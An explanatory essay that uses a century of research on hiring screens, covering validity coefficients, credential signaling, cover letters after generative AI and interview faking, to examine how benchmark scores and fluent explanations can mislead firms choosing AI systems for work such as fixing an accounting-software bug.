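# Telling fluent talk from real competence: what hiring screens teach about testing AI systems

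## Why fluent candidates are hard to judge, and how a screen is itself tested

A screen is any procedure for deciding whether a candidate is fit for a job, such as an interview, a written test, a trial task or a look at a degree certificate. Psychologists have studied screens for about a century to learn which ones pick out people who go on to do the work well, and which ones mainly pick out people who make a good impression. The same problem arises with AI systems, especially large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can explain how to do almost anything, whether or not they can do it.

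Suppose a firm's accounting software has a backlog of defects, including one that makes the month-end report count some refunds twice. The firm can hire a programmer or use an AI system to repair them, and it asks one of each how they would fix the refund bug. The programmer describes reproducing the fault on a copy of the data, tracing it to the query that joins refunds to invoices, correcting the query, and rerunning old reports to check that nothing else has changed. The AI system gives much the same answer, faster and a little better organised. Both accounts are convincing, but the firm still doesn't know whether either candidate would get the report right.

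So far the firm has observed fluency, meaning ease, polish and confidence in speech or writing, whether or not the content is true. It needs competence, meaning reliable success at the job's tasks under ordinary working conditions. The two overlap, since people who know a subject often talk about it well. But an interview assesses knowledge only through talk, so skill at talking affects the score. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, consider this fair in sales, where talking is part of the work. For a tax accountant they count it as error, because a lively candidate may outshine one who seems a little distant but is better at tax. The overlap is probably weaker still with AI systems, since nearly every current model writes well and good writing therefore doesn't help anyone choose between them.

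### How researchers test a screen

To find out whether its interview works, the firm would need each person's interview score and a measure of how well that person later did the job, for a large group of people. Psychologists call this measure of job performance the criterion. The criterion is usually a supervisor's rating of overall performance, though for defect repair the firm could also count the repairs that still held a month later.

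The validity coefficient is the correlation between people's screen scores and later ratings of their work. To calculate it, we convert each score to the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average score, do the same for the ratings, multiply each person's two figures together, and average the products. The result lies between -1 and 1. At 0, the scores don't predict the ratings, and at 1, they rank people in exactly the same order as the ratings.

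Researchers gather the numbers in two ways. In a predictive study, they usually test applicants and later collect the ratings of those the firm hired. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work at the firm. Concurrent studies are quicker, and they make up about 80% of the studies behind the published averages, according to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

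The raw coefficient is normally too low, for two reasons. First, ratings are unreliable. Two supervisors who rate the same employee agree only in part, and the average reliability of their ratings is about .61 for non-managerial jobs and .46 for managerial ones. No screen can predict the part of a rating that comes from one supervisor's quirks, so researchers divide the raw coefficient by the square root of the reliability. A raw .25 with a reliability of .60 becomes .32.

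Range restriction is the other reason. Suppose the firm hired only people who did well in the interview. Its employees now all have high interview scores, the scores hardly differ, and a column of numbers that hardly differ can't correlate strongly with anything. The firm wants to know how the interview would do among applicants, who differ much more. In the simplest case, where the screen alone decided who got in, the correction is

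corrected r = U·r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1)·r²)

where U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. If applicants' scores spread half as widely again as employees' scores, the .32 becomes .45. If they spread only a sixth more widely, it becomes .37. So the choice of U can move a published figure by as much as the choice of screen.

Sackett and colleagues found a mistake in how analysts corrected for restricted scores. Most studies don't report how widely the applicants' scores spread, so analysts who pooled studies took the average restriction from those that did and applied it to all of them. But that average comes from predictive studies, where restriction can be heavy because the employer often hired on the test being studied. In a concurrent study, the employees were hired some other way, so their scores are restricted only to the extent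 that the other method picked the same people. This effect stays small unless the old basis for hiring and the new test correlate at about .70 or higher, and different kinds of screen rarely correlate above .50. Analysts had therefore applied a large correction to the concurrent studies, four-fifths of the total, when most of them needed little or none. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for one, because they preferred an underestimate to an inflated figure.

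### The figures, and the argument about them

The older figures come from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which was the standard reference in the field for decades. Sackett and colleagues published their revision in 2022 and explained its practical consequences a year later. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job.

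| Screen | 1998 | Revised | Lower 80% credibility value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | -.01 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | -.07 |

The last column matters as much as the averages. Coefficients differ between settings even after the corrections, and in about one setting in ten the true coefficient is below the value in that column. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of settings runs from .18 to .66, so an employer who adopts one may end up with something no better than an ordinary unstructured chat. One likely cause is that "structured" covers many different designs. Huffcutt and Murphy count as many as 18 elements of structure, of which the average interview uses six, and the six differ from study to study. A cautious employer might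 prefer the job knowledge test, which has a slightly lower average but a higher value in the last column.

The revision started a dispute, mostly about tests of general cognitive ability. Their coefficient fell from .51 to .31, and then to .23 in a newer set of 113 studies from this century. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) objects that the new figures depend on too many subjective decisions. Kulikowski argues that employers look for people who can reason and learn, whether or not they give a formal test, and that people drift towards jobs that suit their ability. Employees in any one occupation would therefore already have a narrow range of ability, so the correction should be included in the calculation. Kulikowski adds that the 1998 figure for ability described jobs of medium complexity, while the revision pooled simple and complex jobs, although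 ability matters more in complex ones. There is also less evidence on structured interviews, with 105 studies of 7,864 people, compared with 884 studies of 88,894 people for ability tests.

Other critics pointed to data from the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US employment service test. Its coefficients were about the same in predictive and concurrent studies, which would suggest that restriction is equally strong in both. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, answered that employers hadn't used this test to select either group, so the comparison leaves the question open. A 1984 review made the right comparison and found that the average raw coefficient for ability tests was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the test, and .26 in those where the employer had used it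 to hire.

They also re-examined the spread of scores. In 1983 Hunter had estimated that employees' scores were only .67 as spread out as applicants' scores. A later reanalysis of the same test's records put the ratio at .77, and adjusting for the smaller differences among people who apply for a given job than across the whole workforce raises it to .86. The worked correction above uses roughly the .67 and .86 ratios, with applicants' scores spread half as widely again as employees' scores in one case and a sixth more widely in the other. The team says, there and in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, that it favours correcting whenever the necessary information is available.

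The reply seems to have the better case on range restriction because it rests on measured spreads, though these come from ability tests and support the interview figures only indirectly. The critics have a stronger case about the criterion. Cucina and Hayes (2023) listed paradoxes that follow from a low figure for ability, including that ability predicts handgun marksmanship better than it predicts supervisors' ratings of overall work. Sackett and colleagues conceded that supervisors' ratings may leave out part of the job and that little is known about what these ratings measure, but added that the 1998 figures also rest mostly on them.

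The firm with the refund bug can leave much of this unsettled. Larger corrections would raise most of the figures in the revised column, but in both columns structured interviews rank above unstructured ones and years of experience rank last.

### What a coefficient is worth

A coefficient of .42 sounds modest, and it helps to turn it into expected performance. Suppose the firm has fifty applicants and takes the top five on its screen. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. (The figure is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off, .1755, divided by the share taken, .10.) If performance rises in a straight line with the score, the expected performance of the people hired is

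expected performance = 1.755 × validity coefficient

in standard deviations above what the firm would get by drawing names from a hat. An unstructured interview at .19 gives 0.33. A structured interview at .42 gives 0.74, which moves the typical hire from about the 63rd percentile of applicants to the 77th. Choosing by years of experience gives 0.12.

The hires still vary a lot. Roughly one in five would turn out worse than the average applicant with the structured interview, and more than one in three with the unstructured one. If the firm's structured interview is one of the weak ones, at .18, the expected gain drops to 0.32, which is no better than with the unstructured interview.

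### When the candidate is an AI system

The firm can run its test on an AI system thousands of times for little money, whereas a programmer will sit it once, perhaps twice. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) asked two models 396 exam questions in three different ways, and collected 50 answers per model to each version of each question. The firm could likewise have an AI system repair the refund bug fifty times from the same starting point and count the failures, which would remove most of the luck from the result. It would have to run these trials in the set-up where the system will work, because the same model can answer a question differently when it starts with no history and when it runs inside a user's logged-in session, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) showed in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*.

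An AI system may also have seen the test during training. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), the most basic weakness of benchmarks is that their questions and answers may already be in the training data.

One decision can also put many identical copies of a model to work, so a fault in the model can turn up in every repair the firm gives it, whereas a bad programmer affects only their own work. Relying on one model also means that losing it can disrupt all the work that depends on it. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, at once. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had been using it. The share of their code submissions that named the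 model fell from 82% to under 1%.

No table of validity coefficients exists for AI screens, partly because there are few candidates to correlate. A study of an interview can include hundreds of people. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026), which examined whether tests of common sense predict performance on related tasks, had 23 models from six families. With 23 independent candidates, a coefficient of .42 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .01 to .71, and models from one family are hardly independent. The study found consistent prediction for only a few of its eight tasks. Those tasks were themselves tests, so the result doesn't show whether common-sense tests predict performance at work.

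Hua's study comes closest to measuring results in actual use. The suspension lasted 19 days, and most of the affected developers moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, against 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that projects accepted within seven days. Access to the stronger model raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval -1.4 to +4.3), so it may have made no difference. The share changed by -0.9 points (-1.9 to +0.2) across five ordinary model upgrades.

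Benchmark scores may still mean something. In the week before an upgrade, developers who later switched were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests accepted, so the acceptance rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had accepted 95% themselves, so acceptance mostly shows that they were satisfied with their own work. Hua also checked measures with more room to change, such as acceptance within an hour and failed automated checks, and those didn't clearly change either. Hua's explanation is that developers hand over tasks the older model can already do. If the accounting defects are mostly of that kind, the firm may gain nothing by paying for an extra eleven points.

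Two other studies compared test results with results in use, though neither produced a coefficient like those for hiring screens. Chang and colleagues compared how often a model answered a question correctly alone with how often people answered it correctly with the model's help. The correlation was .45 or .46, depending on whether people tried the question themselves first, while two measurements of the same thing would have correlated at .88 or more. This correlation was calculated across questions, for two models from 2024, so it can't show whether the better-scoring model is the better one to use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers used simulation to forecast how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of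 the 11 cases where a rate had changed by half or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where rates had stayed fairly steady. The design resembles a predictive study of a hiring screen, except that it predicts misbehaviour instead of competence. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes making something similar routine for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Agents would be ranked by how well their standing on known tasks predicts their standing on new ones.

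Even a firm that collected its own results could misread them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. For difficult requests, the older model succeeds 30% of the time and the newer one 70%. The newer model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and an excellent draft encourages the user to try something harder next. In the second round, the newer model receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the older model receives 10 difficult and 80 routine. Over both rounds, the newer model succeeds about 81% of the time and the older one about 87%, although the newer one is at least as good on both kinds of request. Good programmers have the same problem when a manager learns to send them the worst bugs. The firm therefore has to sort the defects by difficulty before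 it compares candidates by the share of their repairs that held.

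## Sifting by credentials and benchmark scores

Testing candidates takes time, so most employers first shorten the list by looking at credentials, which are evidence of skill earned elsewhere, such as a degree, a certificate, years of experience or a published test score. The programmers who apply to repair the accounting software might list a database certificate, and the company selling an AI system will list its benchmark scores. Reading either takes the firm almost no time. How much the firm learns depends largely on how hard the credential was to get and who would find it hard.

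### When a credential separates people

The standard account is the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which treats hiring as a purchase under uncertainty. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they have to judge by what they can observe. Applicants can't change some of those things, such as their age, but they can acquire others, such as education, with money and effort. Spence called the ones they can acquire signals. A signal distinguishes applicants only if the able ones can acquire it more easily, taking fees, time and tedium into account.

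Suppose a database certificate adds 10 to what a programmer earns from a contract, in thousands of dollars. A skilled programmer spends 6 on fees and evenings of study. An unskilled one has to study far longer and resit the exam, which comes to 14. The skilled programmer gains 4 and gets the certificate, while the unskilled one would lose 4 and doesn't bother. The firm can now tell them apart, even if the course taught nobody anything. The condition is

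cost to the skilled < premium < cost to the unskilled

Now suppose the exam moves online and anyone can pass it by copying the answers, at a cost of 1. Both programmers would gain 9, so both get the certificate and the firm learns nothing from it. Once employers notice that certified programmers are no better than average, they stop paying extra for them.

Spence's example shows that a credential can sort workers perfectly and still be wasteful. Each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer, and each worker in the other is worth 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2, and it makes nobody more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, so y\* must be above 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1,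 so y\* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts everyone correctly, so the employer's experience confirms its beliefs. But within that range, a higher requirement costs the productive workers more and gives the employer no extra information. If the groups are equal in size and the requirement is 1.5, productive workers end up with 1.25 after their costs and the others get 1. Both groups would do better if the employer couldn't tell them apart and paid everyone 1.5.

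### What certificates predict

Schools are a good place to check whether a real certificate meets Spence's condition, because pupils sit tests every year. Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, used the scores of more than 600,000 New York City pupils in grades four to eight. Of the more than 50,000 teachers the city had hired in six years, 46% had regular certificates, 34% had none and 20% had come through alternative programmes.

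Kane and colleagues found that pupils with certified and uncertified teachers scored almost the same in maths when they compared pupils with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, in similar classes and schools. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations in favour of the uncertified teachers. Without those adjustments, pupils with uncertified teachers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower, but these teachers more often worked in schools where pupils were already behind. No other route into teaching differed from regular certification by more than about 0.03. Individual teachers differed much more, with the best quarter of elementary maths teachers raising scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter. The researchers concluded that a teacher's first two years in the classroom are a better guide to later results than the certificate.

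These figures cover only teachers who were hired. Schools may have turned away the weakest uncertified applicants, so the certificate could still help sort a wider pool. Test scores also measure only part of what teachers do.

A more demanding certificate was better at identifying effective teachers. The US National Board for Professional Teaching Standards certifies experienced teachers after scoring videos of their lessons and essays about their teaching. *National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness* (Cantrell, Fullerton and colleagues) used random assignment of elementary classes in Los Angeles to compare applicants with other teachers. Pupils of highly rated applicants did better than the comparison teachers' pupils, and pupils of poorly rated applicants did worse. One plausible reason is that the Board looks at actual lessons, while a regular certificate mostly records courses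 and exams.

Certificates can also raise people's earnings without making them better at the work. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2019), in *Do Digital Skill Certificates Help New Workers Enter the Market?*, followed 46,791 freelancers on a large online platform that offered more than 300 multiple-choice tests, on subjects from Java to English. Freelancers who passed could display a badge. Clients never saw failures, and freelancers who failed could retake the test after one to six months. The researchers compared each person's projects in the 14 days before a test with those in the 14 days after, reasonably assuming that two weeks is too short to learn a skill such as a programming language.

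One more certificate raised the value of a project by 9.7%, or about $30. Certificates hardly helped people win work, adding about one project for every 63 certificates. Clients' ratings of the finished work didn't change, but most ratings on such platforms are close to five stars, so a difference in quality could easily fail to show up. The gain was larger for newcomers, whom clients knew least about. The published version, *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2022), likewise attributes the higher earnings to less uncertainty among employers and finds no rise in productivity.

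The certificates changed what clients believed, but there is some reason to doubt that the clients were right. Among freelancers with similar ratings and work histories, those with more certificates earned less per project, by about 1% for each certificate. Kässi and Lehdonvirta think that people whom clients tended to overlook took more tests to make up for it. If the firm sees two profiles on such a platform, it shouldn't assume that the one with more certificates belongs to the better programmer.

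### Cover letters once anyone could write a good one

Writing a cover letter takes less effort than earning a certificate, and generative AI made it easier still. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job.

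Before ChatGPT, employers cared a good deal about these letters. A letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing, but those who spent longer wrote better letters, and workers with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert follow Spence in arguing that a tailored letter was a sign of ability because the effort came more easily to able workers.

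In April 2023 the platform added a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Its proposals averaged 11.9 on the scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024 employers valued a letter one standard deviation better only as much as a $15 lower bid, and letter quality no longer predicted whether the worker would finish with five stars. The time a worker spent still predicted this, but employers can't see it. Letter scores varied more than before, so employers could still have picked out the tailored letters, but they had less reason to.

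To estimate how this affects who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without letters. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, because without letters workers compete mostly on price, and more able workers tend to have slightly higher costs. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers as a group lost nothing because the lower wages made up for the weaker hires. These results describe a hypothetical market in which letters carry no information at all, and the model infers "ability" from how workers bid and how much effort they put in.

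The effect on the platform itself looks milder. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million bids from eight months of 2023. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the writing tool, which let the researchers compare them with everyone else. The tool made letters more tailored, most of all for workers whose earlier letters were poor. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, starting in the first month, and it fell further among employers with recent hiring experience. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs on the platform, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%.

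Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. This doesn't refute the simulation's hiring figures, since totals can stay level while different people get the jobs, but it is evidence against a quick fall in wages. They regard the result as preliminary because it covers only the first five months with the tool.

Experiments elsewhere suggest the same, though the effects are modest. Bo Cowgill and colleagues found that generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones, according to Columbia Business School. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not increase interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to.

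The accounting firm should therefore give little weight to a well-written application and look at what the programmer has done. In Galdin and Silbert's data, reputation scores still predicted five-star completion after ChatGPT arrived. Years of experience, however, barely predict performance. Relying on past work also puts good programmers who are new to the market at a disadvantage, because they have no record to show.

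### Benchmark scores as credentials

Like a certificate, a benchmark score comes from a test that someone else chose and ran. Developers sometimes even reuse human exams. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, give the example of AGIEval, which takes questions from tests such as the SAT, the US law school admission test and China's bar exam. They point out that some of these exams predict little even for people. In one study, scores on the US medical school admission test predicted scores on later multiple-choice exams but not how well new doctors treated patients in their first year of residency.

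In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez later showed that this ranking compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it in July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers. Among people who passed, the estimate was about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, the part most like a lawyer's work.

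Even from a correct percentile, a law firm could have learned less about GPT-4 than about a graduate. The bar exam doesn't test whether someone will notice that a client's story has changed since last week, or ask for a missing document before drafting a contract. This gap matters little for human candidates, because people who can pass the exam have usually already picked up such habits. In people, tested and untested skills tend to go together, since both draw on the same general ability and the same years of study.

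If exam scores correlate at .60 with an untested skill, someone two standard deviations above average on the exam should be, on average, 2 × .60 = 1.2 standard deviations above average on that skill. If the correlation is .10, the expected advantage is only 0.2. An employer who has spent years hiring people has a rough sense of how strong the correlation is for people. For AI systems, it has to be estimated from data on AI systems, and it may differ a lot from one skill to the next. A model may have been trained on thousands of worked exam answers but very little of the routine correspondence in which lawyers catch their mistakes.

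People still use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on others. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people make these predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* Participants saw whether a question had been answered correctly, then judged how likely a right answer to a different question was. The researchers collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task and found them consistent enough for software to predict. They then checked how models performed on the questions that people with those beliefs would give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones, because their right answers to hard questions led people to trust them on other questions, including some they got wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those in the study,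 but a higher average score doesn't automatically remove the problem, which comes from the mismatch between where people expect mistakes and where they occur.

The firm might make this error with the refund bug. Suppose an AI system explains a difficult accounting rule correctly. A programmer who could do that would almost certainly also know to try a repair on a copy of the data first, but the firm should check whether the AI system does this.

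### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

A benchmark score can also mislead about the skill the benchmark is named for. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were presented as measures of something broad, such as reasoning, without clearly defining it. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

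The missing statistics matter when scores are close. If a model passes 70% of 500 tasks, and we treat the tasks as a random sample of the work, the standard error is √(.70 × .30 ÷ 500), or about 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is nearly 3 points, or somewhat less if they tend to pass the same tasks. A two-point lead on a leaderboard may therefore be due to chance.

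Averages can also hide weak spots. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a result on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the overall score was 54% but scores on different topics ranged from 27% to 74%. Similarly, a system might do well on a benchmark of software repairs because most tasks involve web pages, and still be poor at the database queries behind the refund bug.

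Bohacek and colleagues also looked for subjects that benchmarks neglect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They measured how strongly the questions in ten common benchmarks activated each feature in a small Llama model. A few features dominated, including one for English Premier League football, and 314 never appeared, including some related to law. Software labelled the features, so some labels may be wrong. A maths benchmark doesn't need to cover law, so the finding is more useful as a warning about collections of benchmarks, because a model can score well on all ten without being tested on the subject an employer cares about.

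### What the scores are still good for

Benchmarks are more informative together than one at a time. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick makes fun of a popular benchmark that includes a question about which place appears in the title of a 1979 Cheap Trick live album. But he argues that benchmarks as a group seem to track some underlying ability, which also shows up in realistic tests of work. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in dozens of models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. So tested and untested skills do go together in models to some extent, at least when the untested skill is another benchmark.

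Much of that agreement comes from comparing small or old models with large or new ones, which are better at nearly everything. An employer usually chooses among a few recent systems with similar scores, so range restriction applies again. If benchmark scores correlated at .80 with results at work across all models, but the leading models' scores spread only a quarter as widely, the correlation among the leading models would be about .32. This may partly explain why Hua's developers, who moved between two strong models with scores eleven points apart, had almost the same share of their code accepted with each.

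Mollick's main evidence for the second part of the argument is GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from their own fields that would take a person several hours. AI models and other professionals did the tasks, and a third group of experts graded the results without knowing which came from AI. The best models beat the human professionals in software development and personal financial advice, but lost clearly to pharmacists and industrial engineers. The models' rankings also changed with the job, with ChatGPT ahead on sales managers' tasks and Claude on financial advisers'. Those models have since been replaced, but their results illustrate how AI can improve overall while its performance still varies widely between jobs.

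When choosing a system to fix the accounting defects, the firm can safely drop any that scores far below its rivals on several software benchmarks. It shouldn't choose between the rest on a gap of two or three points. If a benchmark publishes results by type of task, the scores for database work and for repairs to existing code will be more useful than the overall figure.

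## What free conversation rewards

Once the accounting firm has a short list, it will probably want to interview the candidates. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems worth asking and forms an overall impression. These interviews predict performance poorly, with an average validity coefficient of about .19, but many employers trust them more than tests or records. Experiments with students show that people can trust these interviews even when the answers are random.

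### Interviews with random answers

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict other students' grade averages for one semester. Each participant interviewed a student for 20 minutes. The researchers then told the participant the student's average from earlier semesters and said it was the best statistical predictor available. Afterwards, 68 of the participants made a second prediction, about a student they hadn't met, from that student's earlier average and a few background facts.

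Participants predicted students' grades better without an interview. Their predictions correlated .61 with actual grades for students they hadn't met and .31 for students they had interviewed. Using each student's earlier grade average as the prediction would have given a correlation of .65.

One group of interviewers got answers that were partly meaningless. They could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions, and after a break halfway through, the interviewee began to follow a secret rule. If the last two words of a question both began with a letter from A to M, or both with a letter from N to Z, the answer was yes. Otherwise it was no. "Do you study on weekends?" got a yes and "Do you study every night?" got a no, whatever the truth. If a share p of the words begin with A to M, then

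chance of a yes = p² + (1 − p)²

With p at .60, this comes to .52, so the answers were close to coin tosses.

These interviewers were as satisfied as the others. They rated their agreement that they had obtained valuable information at 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.00 for a group who got truthful answers to the same kinds of question and 3.12 for a group who could ask anything. The differences between the groups in both ratings and accuracy could be due to chance.

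Dana and colleagues offer two explanations. People can build a coherent story from almost any set of answers, and irrelevant details distract them from the facts that predict the outcome. They describe a woman who arrived at a job interview 25 minutes late and impressed the panel with her composure. She had the wrong time and thought she was five minutes early. Nobody on the panel asked anything that would have tested their impression.

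The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than these correlations suggest. The first study had only five interviewees, two of whom took part in two semesters, so its results depend on seven grade averages. Across those seven, earlier and later grades correlate at .62, but the correlation rises to .84 without the case that rose from 2.81 to 3.35 and falls to .50 without the one that rose from 3.32 to 3.80. The prediction without an interview also always came second, when participants had already had some practice.

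In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight interviewees. Their predictions correlated .28 with actual grades after an interview and .26 without one, so watching an interview neither helped nor hurt. The harm is still statistically significant when the researchers combine the two studies, but it comes from the first. Viewers again found random interviews as informative as truthful ones. When the researchers told them that half the recordings were random, they still took 19 of the 32 random ones for truthful. In a third study, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none.

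All of these judges were students, but experienced people seem to have similar trouble. *Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel Vecchiola, Culbertson and Madrid, 2016) reports two studies of people responsible for hiring. Those who saw unstructured interview information as well as test scores were more overconfident in their predictions of job performance than those who saw only the scores. Dana and colleagues also describe an accidental experiment at a medical school in Houston. In 1979 a change in the law forced the school to admit 50 applicants it had rejected largely because of their interviews. After training and a year of practice, they had done about as well as the students the school had preferred.

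Earlier grades are an unusually good predictor of later grades, since both measure the same thing. A firm hiring a programmer rarely has such a good record, so an interview can do less harm to the accuracy of its predictions.

### What candidates do and what interviewers notice

Unlike the students in these experiments, job candidates have something to gain by making a good impression. Psychologists use the term impression management for everything candidates do to be seen favourably, from honest self-promotion to invention. In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion (2007) studied the dishonest kind and found that over 90% of undergraduate job candidates had faked in some way. Between 28% and 75%, depending on the type of faking, had done something closer to lying, such as claiming skills they didn't have.

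These percentages include anyone who had ever done such things, and most did them sparingly. In one of the studies, 260 final-year students rated how much they had used each tactic, from 1 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very great extent"). Average ratings for the various kinds of invention ranged from 1.35 to 2.20. Flattery and pretended agreement were more common, with averages from 2.32 to 3.14.

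Interviewers are poor at spotting impression management. Roulin and colleagues (2015), in *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview*, ran five experiments with 246 professional and 270 novice interviewers and compared their judgements with what coders had found in the recordings. The interviewers detected deceptive tactics less well than honest ones, and experience didn't help. Their beliefs about who was using these tactics were also related to their ratings, so an interviewer who tries to correct for deception may well penalise the wrong candidate.

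Roth, Klehe and Willhardt (2021) report in *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire* that deceptive candidates leave some clues. They put 182 students through a practice selection interview, offered €25 to each of the top tenth, and afterwards asked them in confidence how much they had faked. Another person separately watched the recordings and noted which answers sounded plausible and where candidates struggled to express themselves, for example by repeating phrases or forgetting words.

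Candidates who faked more gave less plausible answers and struggled more. The interviewers gave lower ratings to implausible answers, but struggling made no difference to their ratings. In standard deviations, the relationship between faking and ratings was

.24 directly + (−.26 × .27) through plausibility = about .17

or .18 once the tiny contribution from struggling is included. The fakers therefore lost some of their advantage, but kept most of it. These are correlations from self-reports, and two coders agreed only moderately on what was plausible. The interviews were also structured, so the results may differ in a free conversation.

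### The Dr Fox lectures

Lecture audiences can be just as easy to impress. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, a study in which an actor posed as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour. They coached him to give a lively, humorous talk full of invented words, contradictions and irrelevant references. The 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators who heard it, live or on video, mostly rated it favourably. But the study had no ordinary lecture for comparison and didn't test what anyone had learned.

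In 1975, John Ware and Reed Williams tested students on lectures that varied separately in content and liveliness. A lively delivery raised students' ratings and made the ratings less sensitive to content. It also raised their test scores, perhaps because they paid more attention. Philip Abrami and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 1982 and concluded that liveliness mainly affected ratings, while content mainly affected learning.

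In a 2013 experiment on fluency, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which the same lecturer used the same script to explain why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly. In the other, she hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more than those who saw the halting one, but both groups remembered about the same amount. The firm could make the same mistake after hearing a clear account of the refund bug, because feeling that you understand an explanation is no evidence that it is right.

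### Longer explanations from AI systems

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is correct. The 301 participants, who mostly lacked expert knowledge of the questions, read a question and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that the model's answer was right.

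The researchers measured how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants did this about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' likely mistakes, but little of it reached the participants.

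In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones had 34. The shortest had about 9 and gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Participants became more confident as the explanations got longer, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

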